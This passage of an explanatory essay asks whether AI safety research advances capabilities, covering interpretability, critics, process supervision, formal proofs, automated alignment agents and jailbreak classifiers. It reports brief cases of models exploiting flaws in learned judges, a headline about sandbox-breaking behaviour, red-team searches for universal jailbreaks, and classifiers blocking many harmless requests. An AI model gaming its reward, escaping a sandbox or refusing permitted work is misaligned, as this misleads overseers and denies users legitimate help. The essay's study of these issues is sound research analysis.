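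The layer makes three learned versions of its input, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and combines them as

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In the example, the shift SSM still holds "a" when the model reaches "2", and the first multiplication lets "2" through because it follows "a". The diagonal SSM stores the "2" for the rest of the sequence. When "a" comes round again, the second multiplication releases it.

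Fu and colleagues then trained larger models on web text and measured their perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, where the model gave probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th token that actually came next, this is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction head task, % | Associative recall, % | Perplexity on web text |
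|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | | | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | | | 19.6 |

H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between GSS and the Transformer. The best model in the table is H3 with two attention layers, but GSS with two attention layers is only 0.2 points behind. Most of the advantage over the Transformer therefore came from combining SSM and attention layers rather than from H3's design. The H3 hybrid also generated text 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer because of the way SSMs carry their state forward and because of faster software, neither of which is related to induction heads.

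Interpretability research contributed to H3, but only to a limited extent. Fu and colleagues took the induction head task from Anthropic's work and, according to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about H3, also drew on that work to sketch how attention solves associative recall. But they credit associative recall itself to another source, and they describe the layer as loosely inspired by linear attention, an approximation to ordinary attention that takes less compute. A team that had never heard of induction heads could have found the same weakness with the recall task alone, so a substitute for Anthropic's work would probably have appeared soon. As an invented example, if H3 sped up progress by 1 per cent and a substitute would have appeared six months later, the formula used above for Constitutional AI implies that Anthropic's paper brought later progress forward by about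 two days.

### From H3 to later models

The case study's writer thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. A reply added that other researchers had credited earlier interpretability work for capability advances, but that none of those advances had reached leading models or persisted as models grew.

Models related to H3 have since done better. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, later developed *Mamba* (2023) with Albert Gu. They built on H3's design and again used an induction heads test, where H3 and Hyena stopped improving early. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists Jamba and Nemotron-H among models that combine Mamba with full attention, while Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear use other recurrent layers instead of Mamba. Developers keep some full attention because recurrent layers' fixed-size summary of earlier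 text can limit precise recall, the weakness that Fu and colleagues tested for.

It is harder to say how much of this goes back to induction heads. H3, which like Hyena is a gated convolution model, passed its two artificial tasks. But *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023), from Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind H3, reports that gated convolutions still struggled with recall on real language. The group trained 17 language models to study the problem and spent weeks devising a better recall test. Nvidia's *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) cites that work, but it also cites a separate, older line of research on linear attention, and a citation does not show that the recall tests changed its design. The lasting contribution of the induction-head work was probably to make recall a standard check on new architectures. This helps designers, but nobody has measured how much time it saved them.

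Interpretability researchers now study the hybrids. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the linear layers help determine what to look for, and the full attention layers then look it up. Designers might use this kind of finding to decide where to put each kind of layer, much as Fu and colleagues used the finding about induction heads.

### Faults, data and rewards

The clearest gains from fixing faults come from researchers who were not working on safety. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues at Meta and Inria noticed that large image Transformers were using patches of plain background as scratch space, which spoiled their maps of the image. They added a few blank "register" tokens for the models to use instead. With registers, Meta's DINOv2 improved from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent on ImageNet and from 46.6 to 47.9 on a test that involves labelling every pixel. Two other models they tried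 barely changed on ImageNet.

Language models have a similar quirk, the attention sink. When no token is relevant to an attention head, the head often puts most of its attention on the first token, whatever that token is. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, give each head a learned way to attend to nothing, which OpenAI compares to attention sinks in the model card. This is good evidence that a leading laboratory used an analysis of attention sinks, but OpenAI did not report how much the change helped.

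Potts also gives the example of better methods for telling a Transformer the order of its tokens, which helped make very long prompts possible. He counts the analysis behind such advances as interpretability, even when it is informal and relies on intuition. Under a definition this broad, interpretability almost certainly improves models, because most engineers study how their networks behave before changing them.

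Using interpretability methods to select training data can also bring measurable gains. Influence functions estimate how a single training example changes a model's predictions. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced them to deep learning in 2017 to explain those predictions. In 2024, Mengzhou Xia and colleagues adapted the idea to choose data for teaching language models to follow instructions. Training on the top-ranked 5 per cent of the data often gave better results on the target task than training on all of it. In 2025, a team at Anthropic instead used a model's internal signals for safety, to flag training data likely to make a model sycophantic or malicious.

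Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has used a model's internal activity to reward it during training. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), its researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read this activity, to detect when Google's Gemma 3 12B was probably making something up. They then rewarded the model for correcting itself. The resulting system was 58 per cent less likely to hallucinate than the original model and did about as well on standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks therefore don't show a gain in capabilities, although customers would pay for fewer false statements. Because the 58 per cent reduction is relative to the original model, it doesn't show how the probes compare with an ordinary fact-checker as a source of rewards.

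Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that its research on probes had informed misuse monitors in the public version of Gemini. The monitors don't make Gemini more capable, but catching misuse with little compute could make it easier to deploy.

### Does the 2022 verdict still stand?

The verdict no longer holds for research into how architectures work, which has measurably improved image models and influenced the design of at least one leading laboratory's language models. Hendrycks might answer that he had excluded work that counts as transparency only in the broad sense of "understanding models better". But H3 is harder to exclude, because this new architecture was motivated by work on induction heads, which was mechanistic interpretability by a laboratory's safety-minded researchers.

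Most other mechanistic interpretability research still seems to do little to advance capabilities. Finding one more circuit (a group of components that together perform some function) rarely shows an engineer what to change. Many attempts to make networks interpretable also make them perform worse. Stephen Casper, a safety researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, gives the examples of forcing a network into separate modules and passing its information through a bottleneck. Probes can make a model more reliable or easier to monitor without changing its general abilities.

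Interpretability's small contribution to capabilities may not last. Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that better tools will help safety and capabilities in proportion, and Potts thinks interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer. He notes that people detected the problem with the flattering GPT-4o update from the model's behaviour, and that as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals helped to fix it. Ngo's *Defining alignment research* suggests that larger capability gains might come first from research on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network during training. He expects most scientific work on them to be more useful for designing better optimisers than for understanding the trained models.

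### Should researchers publish their findings?

After H3, several people argued that interpretability researchers should keep some results private. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case. They would publish low-risk work widely, but initially share work that could greatly advance capabilities only with a few trusted people. They consider probing, other detection methods, and further evidence for known findings safer to publish than basic insights that could change architectures or training. They also warn that a few publications will account for most of the harm and most of the benefit, so a researcher who has safely published five minor results has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

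Nate Soares has long supported interpretability research, but if he could coordinate everyone, he would like a large community to share its findings freely among its members, keep them from the outside world and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He guesses that the field is not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he accepts that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expects that a field successful enough to matter for safety would find serious capability improvements first. He also thinks that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with open capabilities research, because it is a much bigger problem.

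A contributor named only as Lucius thinks alignment may require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that performs about as well as GPT-2. He expects anyone with that much insight to be able to build far better architectures than today's, since researchers found the current ones largely by guesswork.

Several people replied that publishing should be the default. In the discussion of the post, one commenter argued that open publication helps interpretability more than capabilities because far fewer people work on interpretability. On this view, a researcher who isn't trying to improve performance is unlikely to do so by accident, since many people who are trying hard find it difficult. Someone answered that the scientists who first studied nuclear fission had not been trying to build weapons either.

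The same difference in numbers can support secrecy, because if most of a paper's readers work on capabilities, they may be the first to find a use for it. One critic liked Anthropic's early work on Transformer circuits but thought publishing it had probably done harm, citing Hyena as something it inspired. He conceded that the work had not yet had much effect, good or bad.

People's views on the downsides of secrecy depend partly on how they expect interpretability to succeed. A small closed group might manage if it takes a single great insight, but if it takes good software, thousands of users need to try the tools and report what breaks. One participant quoted a writer who would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

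Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, worries more about which projects people choose than about whether they publish. He thinks most research that would do harm if published is probably not worth doing, and he would be sad to see the field give the most prestige to work that makes models better. One suggestion in the discussion of the H3 case study was to study a model's values rather than its workings in general, because any use of the results would then be more likely to be for alignment. The reply was that broad exploration can uncover problems nobody knew to look for.

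H3 only weakly supports the case for secrecy. Keeping the induction-head paper private would have withheld one of the two tests that Fu and colleagues used, but the other was already public. Secrecy would also have kept the paper from safety researchers outside the trusted group. It would make more sense for a finding that engineers could use directly to train a much better model, and none of the interpretability results discussed here came close to that.

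## Do methods for checking AI work also train better AI?

Scalable oversight and formal verification both give developers ways to check an AI system's work, and developers can use those checks to train the system. Even so, published rankings of how much each area also advances capabilities usually place scalable oversight high and formal verification low, a difference that needs explaining.

A developer can use a checker in at least three ways. It can have a model write many answers and keep the best one, train the model to imitate the answers that pass, or use the verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. The gain from the first is easy to calculate. If a model solves a problem in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

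$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer in 50 attempts. A perfect checker would always find it, while a useless one would leave the success rate at 5 per cent. A better checker therefore makes the same model more useful even without retraining.

### Critic models

A critic model writes comments on what is wrong with an answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic model OpenAI built to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. RLHF depends on those ratings, so a contractor who misses a bug will reward the code that contains it.

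To train the critic, the researchers needed code with known faults. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train a model from the GPT-4 family.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. By a rough extrapolation, matching its bug detection without the special training would have taken about 30 times as much computing power in pretraining.

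McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6 per cent of the time.

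The 24 per cent figure covers only answers in which the critic had reported a fault, not the whole set. Reviewers may also be more likely to agree with a criticism they have just read. Even so, the critic found hundreds of errors in data for OpenAI's main product. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo cites this finding to support his prediction that unaided people will find it increasingly hard to label AI outputs correctly.

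Better data should produce a better model, but McAleese and colleagues did not test this. The test would have required training one model on ratings that contractors made with CriticGPT and another on ratings made without it, which they considered too expensive. They also say the gain might not appear, because a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own. CriticGPT often reported bugs that did not exist, though contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

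### Grading every step

Outcome supervision trains a reward model on whether a solution reaches the right answer, while process supervision trains it on whether each step is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compared the two on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. It favoured process supervision partly for safety reasons. A model rewarded only for final answers can learn to reach them through bad reasoning, whereas feedback on steps encourages reasoning that people have endorsed and can follow.

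People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a process reward model learned to predict the labels. If it gives step $t$ a probability $p_t$ of being correct, a solution with $T$ steps scores

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t.$$

Ten steps with a probability of 95 per cent each give a score of 0.60. If the probability of one step drops to 20 per cent, the score falls to 0.13, so a single bad step can give a long solution a low score.

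The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems by picking the highest-scoring of many attempts at each. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each, it chose a correct solution 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for an outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but process supervision also did better in smaller experiments that used the same solutions for both methods.

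Lightman and colleagues say that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. They welcome this because it gives developers a reason to adopt the method. In the three-model picture, process supervision makes the whole system a model C, although the researchers didn't change the model that wrote the solutions and only got better at choosing among its attempts.

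The gain is less clearly a side effect, because better mathematical reasoning was one of the project's aims. The project also mixed the two kinds of research in its data. The text used to prepare its large models for mathematics included about 500 million tokens of data on grading critiques. All the large models were trained on this text, so the comparison does not show how much it helped.

Later researchers wanted to avoid the cost of human labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) states the new purpose in its title. *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking proofs, describes how an earlier method, Math-Shepherd, labels steps automatically. Math-Shepherd has a model continue from a given step several times and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer, so a step where eight out of ten succeed might score 0.8.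 This keeps the detailed training signal but removes the human endorsement of each step, which was a large part of the case for safety.

### What reasoning models adopted

DeepSeek's R1, the best-documented reasoning model of early 2025, did not use process supervision. DeepSeek tried it and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. The company found that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and judge, and that a model in training learns to exploit flaws in a learned judge. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that process reward models typically failed on mathematics harder than the standard test sets and did worse than critic models.

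R1's gains in mathematics came mainly from automatic checks of final answers, and safety research contributed little to those checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using a learned model to judge individual steps makes the scoring opaque and open to gaming again, problems that exact checks had removed.

But exact checks only work on tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, developers have turned to models that judge answers. To train Kimi K2, released in July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI combined rewards from checkable tasks with rewards from the model's own judgments of its answers against written criteria. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek described in November 2025, more closely resembles the critic study. DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in written proofs and score the proofs, and added a check on whether the faults were real. It then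 used the scores as rewards for a model that wrote proofs. The resulting system reached gold-medal standard on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is good evidence that a critic can train a more capable model, as McAleese and colleagues had assumed. It is weaker evidence that their study sped up capabilities progress, because several groups were already using models to judge other models' answers, as in Constitutional AI, and DeepSeek might well have built the same system without the study. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few details of how they train their reasoning models, so outsiders can't tell how much oversight research contributed to them.

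### Weak teachers and strong students

Critics and step-by-step grading are meant to improve the checker, while weak-to-strong training is meant to get good behaviour from the model despite a poor checker. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to simulate a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves, with a small model in place of the people.

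They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. A much larger model then learned from those labels. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the large model on correct labels. If the teacher scores $s_w$, its student $s_{ws}$ and the copy with correct labels $s_c$, the performance gap recovered is

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{s_{ws}-s_w}{s_c-s_w}.$$

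If the teacher scores 60, the student it trains scores 75, and the same student trained on correct answers scores 90, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half when it learned language tasks from a GPT-2-level teacher. Adding a term to the training objective that favoured GPT-4's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent.

Burns and colleagues say the aim is to get the strong model to use what it already knows, which the weak teacher could not have taught it. Hendrycks and Ngo had the same worry about extracting hidden knowledge. If the method worked well, a developer could train a model to write programs too large for any person to grade, and customers would value that as much as safety researchers would.

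Weak-to-strong training has not worked that well so far. None of the methods in the 2023 study succeeded in every setting, and the results were especially poor for predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task closest to a product. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that two of its researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the gap in seven days, working with small open-weight models. A group of Claude agents then raised this to 97 per cent in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared in production. Weak-to-strong training could plausibly advance capabilities a lot, but no public evidence shows that it has.

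### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification checks work much more strictly. In a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, people write mathematical statements and proofs in a precise language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules.

To prove the statement "if A is true, then if B is true, A is true", we assume A, then assume B, and conclude A from the first assumption. In Lean, this proof is a function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns the proof of A, written `fun a b => a`. Lean would reject a version that returned the proof of B, however persuasive its comments were.

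Lean's proof checking provides an almost ideal reward for reinforcement learning, because the model earns 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. Google DeepMind used such rewards to train AlphaProof, announced in July 2024. One model translated a large collection of problems into Lean, and another learned to prove them by trial and error. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, giving the two systems a combined silver-medal score. Experts had to translate the competition problems by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them.

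A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems in ordinary language, without a proof assistant, so Lean rewards were not necessary for olympiad mathematics. They may matter more for research, where no answer key exists and experts need a long time to check each proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and cautioned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. This shows that Lean is useful for checking a large volume of output, but not how much it contributed to the model's training.

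Exact checks can also improve reasoning outside Lean. *LeanPRM* uses Lean to label the steps of proofs, then uses those labels to train a model that judges reasoning from ordinary-language text alone. The work belongs to both formal verification and process supervision, so a funder who ranked those areas far apart would have trouble deciding where to rank it.

Little of this progress is a side effect of AI safety research, though. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 as a tool for verifying software and mathematics, and mathematicians built much of its library. AlphaProof was a mathematics project. If AI safety researchers had ignored proof assistants, developers would still have had a good reason to train models with them.

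### Proving that an AI system is safe

Safety researchers mostly have a different use in mind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

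The result might be a proof that a power grid controller has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout. The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. If the world model leaves out a kind of storm, the proof doesn't cover that storm. Nobody knows how to write a complete specification of "harm" for a general assistant.

Verifying a finished system does not make it more capable, but it could make the system more likely to be deployed. For example, a power grid operator might install a controller only if it has been formally verified. Building a good world model is less clearly harmless, because an AI system could also use the model to plan.

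The proposal depends most on automated provers. Researchers needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating-system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and that much human work would be impractical for every AI system and update. A prover that could do this work would also provide training rewards for mathematics and programming.

Formal verification therefore deserves its low ranking when it means checking a claim about an existing system, as it did in Bucknall and colleagues' ratings. Research on better provers should rank closer to scalable oversight. It looks worse than scalable oversight in one respect, because mathematicians and programmers can use a better prover immediately, while the safety benefit depends on world models and specifications that do not yet exist. But its counterfactual impact is probably smaller, since companies already pay for provers.

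### Automated alignment research

A checker can also guide an AI agent that does research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Chen was a fellow at Anthropic, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

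For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open-weight model. Each read a literature survey, proposed a method and wrote a short paper. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip and posted the result for the other agents to see. The agents continued for up to 48 hours. They could not see the test questions or copy behaviour from a stronger model.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scores $b_i$ on benchmark $i$, the trained model scores $s_i$ and a perfect score is 1, the method's overall score on $n$ benchmarks is

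$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s_i-b_i}{1-b_i}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Each fraction is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. Multiplying the fractions keeps an agent from getting a high overall score by doing well on one benchmark and neglecting another. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.7 and 0 average 0.5, but multiplying them gives 0.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations.

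Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

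In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised that version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released after full alignment training. The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples. The test measured only the ten failures, so it does not show that Anthropic could have skipped the rest of the training.

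The study provides little evidence about capability externalities because it checked only for losses in capability. The agents had to discard a method if the trained model did clearly worse than the original on tests of knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. A method that made the model better at mathematics would have passed. Reporting gains as well would provide the before-and-after measurement that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed.

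### Can the same agents improve capabilities?

The research loop does not depend on what the benchmarks measure. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had already given agents a similar job with capability as the goal. Each agent got ten hours on one graphics chip, a target benchmark in an area like mathematics, programming or using software tools, and a small model that had completed only pretraining.

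The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the developers' own finished versions. Much of the gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since the original models scored 18.1 per cent when their prompts included a few examples. Agents sometimes beat the developers on narrow targets. One trained a Google model to score 89 per cent on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67 per cent.

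These scores come from older agents than the ones Chen and colleagues used. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems from other groups that have since raised PostTrainBench scores by organising the agents' work better. One guides agents through planning, preparing data, training and evaluation, much as the safety study did. RSI-Dojo itself generates practice tasks so that a model can learn to do this kind of research.

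Chen and colleagues published their code, and a capability team could replace the safety benchmarks with its own. But PostTrainBench appeared five months before their study, so that team already had a public example to work from. The study's main contribution to capabilities research may be its evidence that agents can do this work well.

Anthropic argues that automation is increasingly important for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Its ability to keep pace depends on whether agents speed up safety research or capability research more. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates five capability areas and five safety areas on how easily AI could accelerate them. The capability areas average 6.45 out of 10 and the safety areas 5.21, mainly because capability researchers get clearer feedback. The ratings combine one person's judgments with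 those of several AI models after about a week's work, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. One commenter expects capability research's advantage to shrink, because measuring capabilities will take longer as AI systems take on tasks that last weeks, while many alignment experiments could stay short.

The forecast's author recommends building tools to automate safety research anyway, but admits a significant risk that they will also speed up capabilities. That risk is highest for work with clear scores, where agents do best. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing results with errors that nobody notices. More automation of the kind that Chen and colleagues tested would not solve that problem. Methods such as better critics might, but developers can also use them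 as training rewards.

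## Do robustness and jailbreak defences bring products to market sooner?

Few defences against attack make a model more capable, and some make it worse, whereas developers can turn a better critic into a training reward. The commercial effect of defences is much clearer. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back its most capable model while strengthening the model's defences, and then put it on sale.

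### Robustness and ordinary accuracy

The best-known defence for image classifiers is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to make its error $L$ small on labelled images. Adversarial training tries to keep the error small even after an attacker has changed each image as harmfully as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

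Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT trained a classifier this way on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its accuracy under attack rose from 3.5 to 45.8 per cent, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. One explanation is that ordinary classifiers rely partly on faint patterns that help identify an object but are easy for an attacker to change. A robust classifier has to ignore these patterns, so it loses the information in them.

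Because of losses like this, Hendrycks thought in 2022 that researchers working on robust image models could easily avoid advancing capabilities. There are exceptions. Cihang Xie and colleagues reported in 2019 that altered images make useful extra training data if the network processes their statistics separately from those of ordinary images. Training this way raised a leading image model's accuracy on ImageNet from 84.5 to 85.2 per cent.

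A 2019 project by Yixin Nie and colleagues shows how adversarial examples written by people can make text models better in general, as Hendrycks thought they did. Nie's team asked people to write reasoning problems that a current model got wrong, trained a better model on them, and repeated the process. Models trained on the resulting dataset, ANLI, set records on several ordinary tests of the same skill. (Ren and colleagues later found that scores on some robustness benchmarks, including ANLI, rise with general capability.) The writers were finding gaps in the model's understanding and producing training examples to fill them, which would help a model even if nobody attacked it.

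### How current defences work

Jailbreak defences for language models, by contrast, aim to stop people from using a skill the model already has. Developers start with refusal training, which rewards the model for declining harmful requests and for answering harmless ones that resemble them. They then add classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that check each request and the main model's answer. If a classifier flags something, the system can stop the answer or pass the request to a weaker model. Developers also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across many conversations, which a check on a single message would miss. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

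Of these defences, only refusal training changes the main model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. In the three-model picture, Fable is a model B. It is safer than the same model without the safeguards and no more capable, so any externality must come from its release.

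A classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Because attacks are rare, most of the blocked requests can be harmless even if the classifier is very accurate. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that the classifier catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. The system would block 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

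### What the defences cost

Anthropic trained its first published classifiers on examples that a language model had written from a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. When Anthropic announced the method, it said that the classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), they added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

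*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cheaper system. A light first check covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. If the first check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a fraction $f$ of exchanges reach the second, the average cost is

$$c_1 + f c_2.$$

Suppose the two checks cost 1 and 25 per cent of the model's own computation, and 4 per cent of exchanges reach the second. The average cost is then 2 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

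The real system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that examined every exchange, and it refused 0.05 per cent of real requests. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on many different questions. They found none that got the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The fortyfold reduction is measured against another design in the same paper, so it can't be applied to the 23.7 per cent figure from 2025.

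Defences that cover more topics interfere with users' work more often. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered most requests about biology and chemistry and a wide range of offensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic said that the classifiers sent requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05 per cent of requests, because a session can contain many requests. But Anthropic also says it deliberately set the classifiers to catch some requests that were probably harmless.

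Fable 5 was hard to misuse. Testers in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. To help detect them, it began keeping business customers' traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, which some customers may not want.

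OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever it uses tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing power this requires as "significant" but gives no figure. The monitoring can also pause or stop legitimate work.

Developers are reducing some of these drawbacks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Anthropic claims that the newer safeguards are just as robust. If so, the change made Fable a better product without making the public safer. The change could still help safety indirectly, because a company that can block requests more precisely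 may be willing to guard against more kinds of misuse.

### Would the companies have released these models anyway?

Jailbreak defences can help a company bring a model to market, because a classifier lets it sell a model that it would otherwise consider too dangerous to offer to everyone. Most customers gain less, since the classifier might block their own requests, so these defences don't quite fit Christiano's argument that practical robustness makes AI products more valuable.

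Anthropic has openly tied the wider release of its models to safeguards. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to all users once its safeguards were strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cyber safeguards. It said its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. According to TechSpot, Anthropic argued that only this much caution could justify a wider release at that stage. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also credits the safeguards with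 allowing the company to offer Fable to everyone.

Without the new classifiers, Anthropic would probably have continued to sell its best model only to selected organisations, though for how long is unknown. Price and computing capacity may also have caused some of the delay in a wider release. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5. Computing capacity was limited, and Anthropic planned to drop Fable from its subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough.

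OpenAI's rules suggest that without adequate safeguards, a model would be released later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, required this. OpenAI said it had expanded its testing of the safeguards to suit such a capable model. It released Astra on 3 September but limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The threat of delay was credible, since OpenAI later shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

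When companies say that safeguards made a release possible, they may be saying so partly to look responsible. But Anthropic and OpenAI both gave up sales while they waited, which makes the claim more believable.

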